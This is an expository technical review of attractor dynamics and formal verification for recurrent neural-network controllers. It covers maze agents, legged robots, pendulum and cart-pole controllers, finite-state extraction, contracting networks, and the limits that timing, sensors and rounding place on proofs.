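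The researchers linearised the memory of one maze agent at 50 points along its loop, leaving out the input, and found only eigenvalues that indicate shrinking. These eigenvalues don't establish that the loop is stable, because the stability of a cycle depends on the product of all the matrices along it. For example, if one step turns (a, b) into (2b, 0) and the next turns (a, b) into (0, 2a), each step has only zero eigenvalues, yet together they turn (0, 1) into (0, 4). The runs with disturbances are better evidence of stability.

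Putting the agent back at the start makes the task repeat, so the loops could be trivial. To test this, Li and colleagues recorded what an agent saw during one round and replayed the recording repeatedly to its network, so that the network's actions no longer affected its input. They started the network from 100,000 random hidden states. A vast number of these starts settled into stable orbits, but on most of the orbits the network's actions differed from those in the recording. In a real maze, a different action leads to a different view, so these "ghost orbits" could not last. Only a few tight clusters of orbits produced the actions that lead to the recorded views.

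An engineer who studied this network only with replayed inputs would therefore list mostly attractors that can't persist in use.

### Reading the route from the cycle

Li and colleagues next asked whether similar routes have similar cycles. They turned each route into a map that is brightest along the route and fades with distance, and they represented each cycle by its centre in the space of hidden states. They then used *canonical correlation analysis*, which finds a weighted sum of the map's values and a weighted sum of the centre's coordinates that rise and fall together across thousands of examples. The method then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

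The first ten pairs all had correlations above 0.7 for both GRU and Mamba agents. As a control, the researchers generated random hidden states that led to the same actions, and the correlations for these fell sharply after three pairs. The distances between cycles also correlated with the distances between routes, at 0.95 for a Mamba agent in mazes and 0.75 for a GRU agent in the game Jumper.

The researchers tested whether the agent uses these dimensions, which correlation alone can't show, by changing the memory of a GRU agent in mazes. An agent that starts a new maze with an empty memory typically needs about 250 steps to settle on a good route. When they gave it the hidden state from a finished cycle in that maze, it needed about 50. It still needed about 50 when they kept only the dimensions that matched the routes and randomised the rest, but about 250 when they did the reverse.

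This is the paper's strongest result because it shows that a small, identifiable part of the memory determines the route. An engineer could in principle read that part and predict where the agent will go. But the researchers tried this intervention only in small mazes, with one kind of network and one training method.

A stable cycle can still produce bad behavior. For example, if the CoinRun agent of Langosco and colleagues played the same level repeatedly, it could settle into a stable cycle that misses the coin every time.

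### Different attractors, different skills

*Implementing Inductive Bias for Different Navigation Tasks Through Diverse RNN Attractors* (Xu and Barak, 2020) links attractors to navigation performance when conditions vary. Xu and Barak took networks of 512 neurons and trained some to track the agent's position and others to remember which wall it had last touched, leaving a third group with random connections. They then fixed the internal connections and trained only the output weights, separately for each task, to find a reward in a square arena of 15 by 15 cells. The agent saw only the eight neighbouring cells.

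The researchers searched for slow points in a typical network from each group. In the position network, the slow points formed a smooth surface on which neighbouring points represented neighbouring places. The wall network had four separate slow points, one for each wall. The slow points in the random network had no clear structure.

These differences matched what the networks did well. Networks trained on position did better when obstacles appeared in random places, because a position stays valid when the agent takes a detour. Networks trained on walls did better when the arena changed size, because an instruction such as "turn left at the north wall" still works in a larger room. An engineer could have guessed from the attractors alone which kind of change would cause trouble for each network.

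That is close to what a safety engineer wants from this kind of analysis, but the evidence is limited. Xu and Barak mapped the slow points of only three networks in detail and used a simpler measure for the others. They also found the settings for the preliminary training by trial and error.

In *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023) trained simulated insects to find the source of a smell in changing wind. They analysed the five best of 14 agents, each with 64 recurrent neurons, and found no fixed points. While an agent was following the plume, its hidden state moved through a funnel-like structure. When the agent had lost the plume, typically for more than a second, its body spiralled or swung from side to side and its hidden state followed a path resembling a limit cycle. Four of the five agents had both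 structures.

Here the cycle occurs when the agent is lost. A monitor could therefore watch for the cycle and raise an alarm, provided the same pattern doesn't occur in normal operation.

### A walking robot

In *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024) analysed a controller for ANYmal, a physical four-legged robot, but ran all their trials in simulation. The controller has a recurrent layer of 128 cells, with 256 numbers in its hidden state, and sends torques to 12 joints 50 times a second.

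During walking, the hidden state follows a loop that grows larger at higher speeds. Rush and colleagues call an earlier finding of this kind unsurprising, since walking is cyclic. Their disturbance experiments are more informative. After a small push to the body, the hidden state returned to its loop within one or two gait cycles. It also returned when they shifted it sideways off the loop. When they shifted it forwards along the loop, the gait continued with a lasting change in timing. An attracting limit cycle should behave this way, because it draws nearby states back to the cycle but does not restore their earlier position along it.

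The network's memory does not generate this cycle alone. When the researchers fixed all the recurrent neurons at their average values, sensor feedback, the legs and the ground were enough to keep the robot walking, at 1.6 metres per second instead of 2. But when they fixed just seven selected memory cells, the robot's rate of recovery after a strong sideways push fell from 100 to 3 percent. An engineer who judged the memory's importance only from normal walking would have badly underestimated it.

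Recovery also depended on timing. Against strong pushes lasting 80 milliseconds, the most robust controller recovered in 98 percent of trials if the push came at the start of the gait cycle, but in only 5 percent if it came 200 milliseconds later. The cycle is the same in both cases, and the robot returns to it after small deviations. Eigenvalues would confirm this return, but they describe only behaviour close to the cycle and can't show how large a push the robot can recover from.

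### Attractors that a search can miss

Random starting states are a poor way to look for rare attractors. If none of 100,000 random starts reaches a certain attractor, then by the 3/n rule, its region of attraction covers at most 0.003 percent of the sampled states, with 95 percent confidence. But with 64 neurons, a region half as wide as the sampled one in every direction contains only about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ of the sampled volume. A region that small could be easy to reach from normal operation and still contain none of the random starts.

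Sussillo and Barak started from states that occurred in use, which avoids this problem for familiar situations. This approach covers unfamiliar situations poorly, because a new input may push the hidden state into a region that no recorded trajectory has visited.

Plots of the hidden state can also mislead, because they usually show only its main *principal components*, the few directions in which it varies most. In the odour-tracking agents, five to eight components account for 90 percent of the variation. Directions with little variation can still matter. In the network that stored three bits, the pulses that switched the memories moved the state mostly in directions outside the three main components. Two trajectories that seem to meet in such a plot may be far apart in the full space, so Li and colleagues also measured there whether their loops closed.

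The largest gap is continuous control without resets. Li and colleagues tested only agents that a program repeatedly returned to the start, and they leave tasks without such resets to future work. They suggest that fixed points or chaotic attractors may replace cycles in those tasks. The controller of a car holding its lane on an empty motorway could plausibly be near a fixed point. In city traffic the input keeps changing without repeating, so the controller need not have a fixed point or a cycle.

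## Using fixed points and cycles in proofs

A fixed point or cycle from a numerical search is only a candidate. The computer rounds its numbers, and the search may have stopped at a slow point. To get from candidates to a guarantee, engineers have to take five steps:

1. Find candidate fixed points and cycles of the closed loop.
2. Prove that a true fixed point or cycle lies close to each candidate.
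3. Prove from the linearisation that the wanted one attracts nearby trajectories.
4. Use a verifier to enlarge the region from which trajectories provably converge to it.
5. Prove that the states that can occur in use contain no other attractor.

### From a candidate to a proof

The one-neuron memory h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)) is small enough to show all five steps. A search gives h = 0.96 as a candidate. The function G(h) = h − tanh(2h) is zero at a true fixed point, and Newton's method improves a guess by replacing h with

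T(h) = h − A·G(h),

where A is roughly 1 divided by the slope of G. Here A = 1.2 works. T leaves a state unchanged only where G is zero, so a fixed point of T is also a fixed point of the memory.

T moves 0.96 by only 0.0025, and between 0.95 and 0.97 it shrinks the distance between any two points to less than 1 percent of its original value. T therefore maps the interval from 0.95 to 0.97 into itself. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a map that shrinks distances in this way and maps a closed interval into itself has exactly one fixed point there. So the memory has exactly one fixed point in this interval, and it lies within 0.0026 of 0.96.

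Rounding errors could still invalidate the calculation, so programs use *interval arithmetic*. They replace each number with an interval and round its ends outwards after every operation, which guarantees that the interval contains the true value.

The fixed point is attracting because the slope 2(1 − h²) is below 0.17 for every h within 0.0026 of 0.96. To show that a cycle is stable, engineers bound the eigenvalues of the product of the Jacobian matrices at its points.

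The fourth step extends the proof to a whole region. From any positive h, the neuron's state gets closer to the fixed point with every update, so the region extends down to the unstable state at 0. In a larger loop, the linearisation gives a quadratic Lyapunov function that works near the fixed point, and a verifier can enlarge the function's sublevel set until a proof fails.

Nothing so far reveals the other stable state, at −0.96. A program can prove that a fixed point exists by examining one tiny neighbourhood, but to exclude other attractors it has to examine all the remaining states. It can cut them into boxes and prove that every state in each box moves. With 12 state variables, as in the quadrotor benchmark, cutting each variable's range into ten gives a trillion boxes. This excludes only fixed points. Excluding two-step cycles takes another calculation, as does excluding three-step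 cycles, and cycles can have any length.

A Lyapunov function for one fixed point rules out all other fixed points and cycles, but only in the region where it is valid. In practice, ruling them out therefore means extending a certificate, or a chain of certificates, over every state that can occur. Engineers still have to do this work when they know the fixed points and cycles, but they can see where to start and which regions can't have a certificate.

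Refuting a claim is much cheaper. One proved cycle away from the target is enough to show that a loop doesn't always converge.

### A pendulum that keeps spinning

Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, used such proofs to compare deep networks with short formulas that do the same job. Many engineers prefer a formula because they can read it. Landajuela and colleagues had published this one in 2021, for swinging up a pendulum and balancing it:

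u = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12ω)/cos θ + 0.27.

Here θ is the angle from upright, ω is the angular speed, and the simulator limits the command u to between −2 and 2. The penalty at each step is θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u². The score is minus the total penalty over 200 steps, so a perfect score is 0.

A simulator advances in small time steps, here of 0.05 seconds. The one used for training calculates the new speed first and uses it to update the angle, a scheme called *semi-implicit Euler*. In *explicit Euler*, the angle changes according to the old speed. Both schemes approximate the same pendulum. These are the average scores over 100 runs:

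| Controller | Training scheme | Explicit Euler, same step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published formula | −150 | −703 |
| New formula, tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 |
| New formula, tuned by evolutionary search | −165 | −659 |
| Network with 10 neurons | −157 | −304 |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |

The published formula performs as well as the deep network in training conditions, but does badly under the other scheme. To find out why, Cyranka and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find the starting states with the highest cost. They then used Newton's method to adjust part of each bad run into a candidate cycle, and tried to prove that a true cycle lies nearby.

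The proof works as it does for the single neuron, but with many more unknowns. For a cycle of m steps, the program treats all m states as unknowns in one system of equations. The loop must take each state to the next and the last back to the first, apart from whole turns of the pendulum. The program then bounds how far a Newton step moves the candidate cycle and how strongly such steps shrink distances nearby. If they shrink distances enough relative to the size of that first move, exactly one true cycle exists in a small neighbourhood around the candidate.

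In ordinary interval simulation, the intervals widen with every step, so following one bad run for 1,000 steps required numbers with 163 binary digits, about three times the usual precision. Solving for all the states together avoids this problem because each state passes through the loop only once in the system of equations.

They proved that the published formula has a 28-step cycle under explicit Euler, in which the pendulum turns a full circle every 1.4 seconds and never stops. They also proved such cycles under both schemes at four smaller time steps. At 0.01 seconds, a turn takes 1.66 seconds under explicit Euler and 2.02 under the other scheme, and at 0.001 seconds it takes 1.84 and 1.87. Because smaller steps approximate the real motion better and bring the two schemes' results closer together, a real pendulum with a continuously acting controller would probably spin too. The formula's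 good score seems to have depended on the coarse time step of its training simulator, where they did not prove that a cycle exists.

One of their own formulas, with an average score of −207, does have cycles in its training simulator. The pendulum can spin forever under this formula, although the average score does not show it.

Cyranka and colleagues describe the cycles as stable, but their theorem proves only that they exist. They infer stability from how they found the cycles, because a simulated run would normally leave an unstable one. This inference is plausible but could be wrong, because Newton's method can also converge to unstable cycles, and one of their bad runs followed an unstable cycle for many seconds before the pendulum settled upright. A bound on the eigenvalues would have resolved the question.

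### A deep controller that never quite comes to rest

In the other task, a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it. The deep network, with hidden layers of 400 and 300 neurons, scored 383 out of 500 in its training simulator and 381 under the other scheme. The best formula's score fell from 334 to 220.

Yet Cyranka and colleagues proved that this deep controller has a cycle too, and they know of no earlier proof of this kind for a deep network. The pole sways up to 3.5 degrees from upright and repeats its motion about every 0.7 seconds. The reward at each step is the cosine of the angle, which is 0.998 at 3.5 degrees, so the swaying barely lowers the score.

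The cycle is mild, but no region that contains it can have a Lyapunov function for the upright position. A barrier function might still prove that the pole stays within 5 degrees of upright, which would be enough for many purposes.

The proof applies to time steps up to 2 percent shorter than the nominal 0.01 seconds. In a simulation, a cycle has to close after a whole number of steps, but a natural swing seldom lasts exactly a whole number of steps. The program therefore treated the step length as another unknown. With a step of exactly 0.01 seconds, the pole probably follows almost the same loop without ever repeating a state exactly.

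### Are short formulas safer?

Cyranka and colleagues conclude that larger controllers are more robust, contrary to the common view that simple ones are safer. Their results are good evidence that a short formula can be fragile, but only weak evidence that a large network is safe. The average scores support their conclusion, but the worst cases are less clear. On the cart-pole task with a time step of 0.005 seconds and the semi-implicit scheme, the worst run they found for the deep network had a penalty of about 396,000, 35 times that of the formula's worst run. They had switched off the rule that ends a run when the cart leaves the track. They also report only one deep network per task, and copies trained with different random seeds can behave differently.

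Some behavior can be predicted by reading a formula. The worst run for one of their pendulum formulas scored −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps, or −1,000π², which is the score of a pendulum that hangs straight down and never moves. Every term in their two pendulum formulas in the table contains sin θ or ω, which are both zero in that state, so the command is zero too. A small push would end this, because the command then makes the swings grow. But nobody could see the spinning by reading the published formula, because it arises from the interaction between the formula and the pendulum over dozens of steps.

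The formulas' simplicity also made proofs easier. Cyranka and colleagues could prove the penalties of long bad runs for the formulas, but not for the deep cart-pole network, because the intervals became too wide. Being easier to check makes a short formula safer only if someone checks it in the closed loop and acts on the result.

### Invariants for a network with memory

A recurrent controller is harder to check than a formula because each command can depend on the whole past. A verifier can *unroll* the network into one copy per time step, but the unrolled network soon becomes too large. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) instead look for an *invariant*, a bound on the network's memory that holds at the start and that every step preserves.

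The example network stores a single number m, which starts at zero. At each step, it outputs ReLU(m + y), where the input y lies between −3 and 3, and stores the result as the new m. The output must stay below 16 for five steps. The invariant is that m is at most 3(t − 1) at the start of step t. This holds at step 1, and each step adds at most 3, so it holds at every later step. The output is therefore at most 15 at step 5. The verifier needs only one copy of the network, with the time and the stored number as extra inputs.

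Their program, RnnVerify, proposes such bounds, checks them with a verifier for feedforward networks, and tightens them if they are too loose to prove the property. On a small network, it took 2.5 seconds to determine whether a property held over 180 steps, while a program that unrolls the network hadn't finished after 24 hours.

The main test used six networks of about 220 neurons that recognise speakers by voice. RnnVerify checked whether small changes to the input over up to 20 steps could make a network rank the second most likely speaker first. It proved that they couldn't in 1,919 of 2,850 cases and reached no conclusion in the other 931. It succeeded less often over longer periods because its bounds grow in proportion to time, while the stored values usually don't.

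These proofs cover the network itself, since its real memory always satisfies the invariant. But they assume a range for the inputs instead of deriving it from a plant, so they don't cover a closed loop.

Fixed points can supply bounds that don't grow over time. In the car that remembers a hidden pedestrian with one neuron, h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + b), a constant glare of b = 0.5 gives a stable state at −0.80. If h is at most −0.80 and b is at most 0.5, then 2h + b is at most −1.1, and the next h is at most tanh(−1.1), which is slightly below −0.80. The controller therefore remembers the pedestrian indefinitely, even if the glare varies, as long as it never exceeds 0.5. The fixed points describe only constant glare, so they don't prove this by themselves, but we can use them to choose the bound.

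### Turning the memory into a finite-state machine

Some researchers replace the network with a simpler model and analyse that. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) converts a recurrent controller into a *finite-state machine*, a table that gives, for each of a limited number of memory states, a command and the next state for each observation.

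They first run the trained network and record its hidden states. They then train a second network to compress each hidden state into a short code of −1s, 0s and 1s, and to reconstruct the state from that code. They insert this second network into the controller, so that all information about the past must pass through the code. They compress the observations in the same way. Finally, they run the controller again, record which code follows which, and merge states that do the same thing.

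For the video game Pong, this left three states and ten kinds of observation, and the score stayed at a perfect 21. In that machine, the current image alone determines the next state, so the controller doesn't use its memory. The machine for Bowling ignores the images and plays a fixed sequence of moves.

On Breakout, the original network scored 773 and the machines only 377 to 423. After clearing the first board, a player has to press the fire button to continue, and the machine never does. The second network had learned to compress common states and reconstructed this rare one badly. This kind of error should worry a safety engineer most, because dangerous situations are also rare. Koul and colleagues don't attempt any formal proofs.

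*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) adds the proof. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model with finitely many states in which the controller has only partial information about the current state. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes checking a recurrent network in such a model as hard in general. But a finite-state machine and a POMDP combine into a larger model with known probabilities for every transition. A program called a *model checker* can then calculate exactly how likely the system is to meet a specification such as "avoid the obstacles until you reach the target".

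If the probability is too low, the model checker identifies the critical states. When the machine's choices there are nearly random, Carr and colleagues continue training the network from those states. Otherwise they extract a machine with more memory. In a small example with three states that look alike, a machine without memory reaches its goal with probability 1/3, and one with two memory states meets the required probability of 0.9. In the largest test, a model with 160,000 states, an agent must avoid moving obstacles on a grid. A machine with nine memory states succeeds with probability 0.98. Finding it took about 2.3 hours, while an established solver ran out of memory.

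This guarantee covers the extracted machine, not the network. If the glare never exceeds 0.5 in the recorded runs, a two-state machine built from them keeps the pedestrian memory forever, and a model checker would confirm this. But the real neuron loses the memory after 12 steps at a glare of 0.6. To transfer the proof to the network, engineers would have to prove that the machine and the network give the same commands after every possible history, which may be as hard as verifying the network directly.

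One way to avoid the problem is to extract a finite-state machine from the network and use it in the network's place. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They use a recurrent network to find good behaviour in models too large for earlier solvers, then extract a machine and calculate its performance exactly. They can estimate the network's own performance only by simulation.

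The method also handles a family of models, for example when engineers don't know which version of the environment the controller will run in. A program finds the model in which the current machine does worst. The network then trains on that model as well, and the cycle repeats. This gives a proven worst case for the whole family, but only for environments written as finite models. For a drone, engineers would first have to divide positions, speeds and angles into a finite number of cells and account for the error this causes.

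### Networks that can have only one attractor

Excluding other attractors becomes easy if the design of the network makes them impossible. Consider the neuron

h(t+1) = tanh(wh(t) + b(t)).

The slope of tanh is never more than 1. So if two copies of this neuron receive the same inputs but start with different memories, the difference between them after each step is at most |w| times its previous size. When |w| is below 1, the copies converge whatever the inputs are, and the network is called *contracting*. For each constant input, a contracting network has exactly one fixed point and no cycles, and we can prove this without a search.

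Contraction rules out the permanent memory that the neuron has with w = 2. In a contracting neuron without input, states that start at the two stored values, 0.96 and −0.96, differ by at most 1.92|w|^t after t steps. The difference falls below 0.1 within 29 steps with w = 0.9 and within 295 with w = 0.99. At ten steps a second, the car's memory of a pedestrian behind a van therefore fades within about 3 seconds with w = 0.9 and half a minute with w = 0.99.

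Bonassi and colleagues describe a similar stability property that also limits the effect of differences in input. If the inputs in two runs differ only slightly, the hidden states end up close together, regardless of where they started. Small sensor errors therefore can't move the hidden state far. They mainly study networks that model a plant, where nobody can measure the right starting value for the hidden state. A controller has the same problem when it is switched on, but one with this property can process sensor readings for a while before it takes over.

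Contraction also helps explain the cycles that Li and colleagues observed in agents that play the same maze repeatedly. The agents receive similar observations each time they return to the start, and the researchers argue that a network settles into the rhythm of a repeating input if differences between its earlier states fade. A contracting network provably settles into exactly one cycle, with the same period as the input, but the evidence for the trained agents is still experimental.

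Revay, Wang and Manchester developed a general version of such networks in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021). Training adjusts a list of numbers without restrictions, and a formula turns every list into the weights of a contracting network. The network therefore remains contracting after retraining, whereas a list of its fixed points becomes outdated. The word "equilibrium" in the name refers to an equation that the neurons' outputs must jointly satisfy at each time step. Solving this equation is slow, so in *R2DN* (2025), Barbara, Wang and Manchester replaced it with a linear system connected to an ordinary deep network. This makes training and use up to ten times faster, with similar accuracy.

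### Contraction in a closed loop

A contracting controller doesn't guarantee a stable loop. In an earlier example, a vehicle was steered by a running average with a weight of 0.3 on the latest distance. That controller is contracting, because any difference between two values of h shrinks by 30 percent per step if the inputs are the same, yet the vehicle weaves from side to side forever. Contraction excludes other attractors only while the inputs don't depend on the commands.

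Wang, Barbara and colleagues avoid this problem for linear plants in *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (2022). They start with a linear controller that already stabilises the plant and add a recurrent equilibrium network to improve its performance. This network receives only the errors in a plant model's predictions. If the model is exact, each command changes the plant's output and the prediction equally, so its effect cancels out of the error. The network's output therefore never returns as input, and the loop is stable for all weights that training can produce.

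The result depends on an exact linear model and steering commands of unlimited size. Once the steering saturates, as it does for the vehicle that starts at 5.1, no choice of weights can help.

### Small networks that people can inspect

*Liquid networks* fix less of the dynamics in advance. In *Liquid Time-constant Networks* (2020), Hasani, Lechner and colleagues describe neurons that follow

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)x + fA,

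where τ and A are constants and f depends on the inputs and on the other neurons. Since f multiplies x, the inputs change how quickly the neuron reacts. The researchers prove that x always stays within a fixed range and that its reaction time has fixed limits.

These bounds don't rule out multiple attractors. For example, a single neuron with τ = 1 and A = 1 that feeds back to itself through f = 1/(1 + e^(−20(x − 0.25))) stays between 0 and 1 if it starts there, but it has stable states near 0.01 and 0.50, with an unstable one near 0.19. It can therefore hold a permanent memory, which a contracting neuron can't, but engineers who use it have to rule out any unwanted attractors themselves.

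Lechner, Hasani and colleagues built a driving controller from such neurons in *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy* (2020). It has 19 neurons and 253 connections, and it kept a real car in its lane. The researchers call it interpretable because it has so few neurons that people can examine what each one does during a drive. But they did not prove that the car stays in its lane. A proof about the loop would also have to cover the larger network that processes the camera images and supplies the neurons' inputs.

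People can also misinterpret a model that is small enough to read. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that the smallest machines for Pong and Bowling put images that look quite different to a person into the same state. This merging is logically correct, but it makes each state's purpose hard to understand. So they started from the larger machines, which have hundreds or thousands of states, and simplified them while preserving every point where the machine reacts to an image.

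Danesh and colleagues then removed these reactions one by one. In all seven Atari games they studied, the machine could ignore the images without losing points, because the games run identically every time and a fixed list of moves is enough. Their Pong controller didn't need the images at all, although a similar, earlier Pong machine had seemed to react to each image without using memory. Someone who saw the controller respond to the ball could reasonably conclude that it was following the ball, and would learn otherwise only by removing the response and checking the score. In control tasks such as balancing a pole, by contrast, some reactions were necessary and made sense.

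## Limits of proofs about models, sensors and arithmetic

In ARCH-COMP 2026, three programs proved that a small network controlling a pendulum meets its specification, while a fourth showed that the same network violates it. All four results can be correct, because the programs assumed different timing. A proof applies to a mathematical model, and the real machine may differ from that model in its physics, timing, sensors or arithmetic. The program that produced the proof may also contain an error.

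### Physics and timing

The pendulum starts 1 to 1.175 radians from upright. It must be within 1 radian of upright half a second later and stay there for another half second. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach modeled the network as reading the state every 0.05 seconds and holding its command in between. The fourth program, immrax, modeled the command as changing continuously. In that model, a pendulum with the largest starting angle and speed is still more than 1 radian from upright after half a second.

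Real controllers run on computers that work in discrete steps, so the three proofs are probably closer to practice. But a network that updates often enough behaves almost like a continuous one. Engineers could therefore lose the guarantee by moving this controller to a faster processor and raising its update rate, even if they left its weights unchanged.

Delays can do the same. If the two-neuron controller steers by a position that is one step old, small deviations still shrink by about 16 percent per step. If the position is two steps old, they grow by about 6 percent per step and the vehicle starts to weave.

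A proof can allow for such differences by covering a range of models. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, consider a car that follows another in a single lane. They assume only that the car reacts at least once every T seconds and that its braking power stays between two limits. They use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a car obeying certain rules never hits the one ahead, however long the trip lasts.

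A proof that covers a range of model parameters usually certifies a smaller region than a proof for a single value. For the two-neuron loop, a proof for every drift factor from 1 to 1.3 certifies starting states within 3.33 units of the centre, compared with 5 units for a factor of exactly 1.2. Someone also has to show that the real factor never exceeds 1.3.

Even generous ranges don't help if the model doesn't match how the machine behaves. Prebet and colleagues worked on a problem that came with a written specification and a simulator. In the specification, the command "brake" always slows a moving car, but under the simulator's supplied settings it lowered a target speed by 5. A car driving at 10 with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and speed up. The proof applied only to the written specification, so they changed the simulator's settings and trained a new network.

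### Images of a runway

When a controller relies on a camera, it is hard even to specify which inputs the proof should cover, because nobody can define "a picture of a runway" in terms of pixels.

Much of the research on this problem uses TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network for steering aircraft on the ground. The network uses images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering command. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

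In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) proved a weaker property for a small network that does this job. As in the earlier taxiing benchmark, a second network generates the images from the position, the heading and two further numbers. They trained this generator against a third network, whose task was to distinguish the generated images from 10,000 flight simulator images.

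The proof divides the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounds the steering commands over all the images the generator could produce there, and the equations of motion then give the cells the aircraft could enter next. The proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if its heading error is reasonably small. If the error starts below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there.

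These results assume that the generator can produce every image the camera will capture. To test this, Katz, Corso and colleagues calculated how far each training image was from the closest image the generator could make. They did not expect exact matches, so the proof may not cover even the training images. They suggest also allowing small changes to each generated image, which could extend the proof to cover them.

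Other conditions would need new images and a new proof. All the images showed one 200-metre stretch of one runway, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to later work. The aircraft's position on the runway can also matter. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) compared a TaxiNet controller with an ideal one that is always given the aircraft's true position. The real network caused additional failures, especially near the runway's edges, and their extent depended on how far along the runway the aircraft started. The generator has no input for that distance, so its two extra numbers have to represent it.

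### Assuming a limit on the error

Engineers can avoid modelling images if they can bound the error in the network's estimates. If the position given to the two-neuron controller is wrong by up to 1 unit, a vehicle that starts within 5 units of the centre still ends up within about 1.4 units of it, because far from the centre the command saturates despite the error. Once the error can exceed 3.57 units, the worst sequence of errors can drive the vehicle out wherever it starts.

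Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, calculate such thresholds for more complicated systems. Let l(x) be the safety margin in state x, here the distance to the runway's edge. Let V(x, t) be the smallest margin that occurs from time t onwards if every error is as harmful as the bound allows. A program starts from the end of the period, where V equals l, and works backwards:

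V(x, t) = min{ l(x), min over e of V(x′(e), t + Δt) },

where x′(e) is the next state if the estimate is wrong by e. (This is a version in small time steps of the continuous equation they solve.) A state is safe if V is positive there. The same calculation can also include disturbances to the plant, such as wind.

The error bounds for the taxiing aircraft came from a set of test images. With bounds wide enough to cover 99.68 percent of the observed errors, the calculation shows that an aircraft starting on the centreline stays on the runway for 20 seconds. When the bounds are widened to cover 99.7 percent, the same controller can fail, though the program also found steering settings that remain safe.

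Although only the remaining 0.32 percent of errors fall outside the bounds, about 47 percent of 20-second runs would contain at least one of them if the camera took ten images a second and errors were independent. The guarantee doesn't cover those runs, though most would probably be safe because the safety calculation assumes the worst permitted error at every moment.

The method avoids much of the error that builds up when a program uses boxes or similar shapes to track sets of possible states forward in time. On a simulated rover, the region of starting states that the set-based verifier NNV marked as possibly unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times the size of the region this method marked. But the method needs a grid over all the states. The taxiing problem has three state variables and needs about a million grid points. Six variables at the same resolution would need about a trillion.

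In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) use error frequencies instead of bounds. They ran a full-size TaxiNet on 11,108 images and counted how often it confused one range of headings with another. For one of the three ranges, it was right 67.5 percent of the time. A model checker can use these frequencies to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The calculation assumes that images seen in operation follow the same distribution as the test images. It also assumes that errors at different steps are independent, although glare could cause the same error many times in a row.

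### Verified controllers on a real car

*Case Study* (2019) describes tests of neural controllers on a real car, a small racer that has to turn a corner in a corridor using a laser scanner. The verification tool Verisig verified seven of twelve networks with the same inputs, and it ran out of time or crashed on the other five. Each network then drove the car ten times. Some surfaces in the corridor were reflective, and a reflected laser ray makes it look as if there is no wall. The researchers ran the tests once with most of these surfaces covered and once with them uncovered.

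| Networks | Runs without a crash, surfaces mostly covered | Runs without a crash, surfaces uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| 6 trained with the algorithm TD3 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| 6 trained with the algorithm DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |

The first two rows and the last two group the same runs differently. On the real car, the training algorithm had a large effect on the results, and whether the network had a proof had little. Two of the verified networks each succeeded in 9 of 10 runs with the surfaces covered, but without covers one succeeded in 0 of 10 and the other in 2 of 10.

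One remedy is to include missing rays in the model. The researchers simulated five missing rays near the corner and reproduced much of the real behaviour. But they could not train a network that coped with these faults, so they had no network that a verifier could prove safe under them. An engineer could still use such a simulation to choose among the networks.

### Rounding and hardware

Verifiers usually treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a processor rounds after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but a network may add thousands of products, and a graphics processor may add them in a different order on each run.

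Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs where rounding error matters and found violations of properties that a verifier had reported as proved. Some verifiers track their own rounding, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that these verifiers still prove statements about the network in exact arithmetic, which is a different mathematical object from the network in use. They built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but badly on certain hardware or software. Every verifier they tested failed to detect the problem in at least some of these networks.

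These networks were deliberately built to fool verifiers. In an ordinary controller, a rounding error in the command usually acts like a very weak gust. If the two-neuron controller's command is wrong by up to one ten-millionth, the edge of the certified region moves from 5 to 4.9999995. A proof with a small margin therefore covers rounding error, if someone can bound that error on the actual hardware. Szász and colleagues expect bounding it to require strong assumptions, such as a fixed order of operations that the verifier can follow exactly. Engineers who download a network from a source they don't trust can't assume that the error is small.

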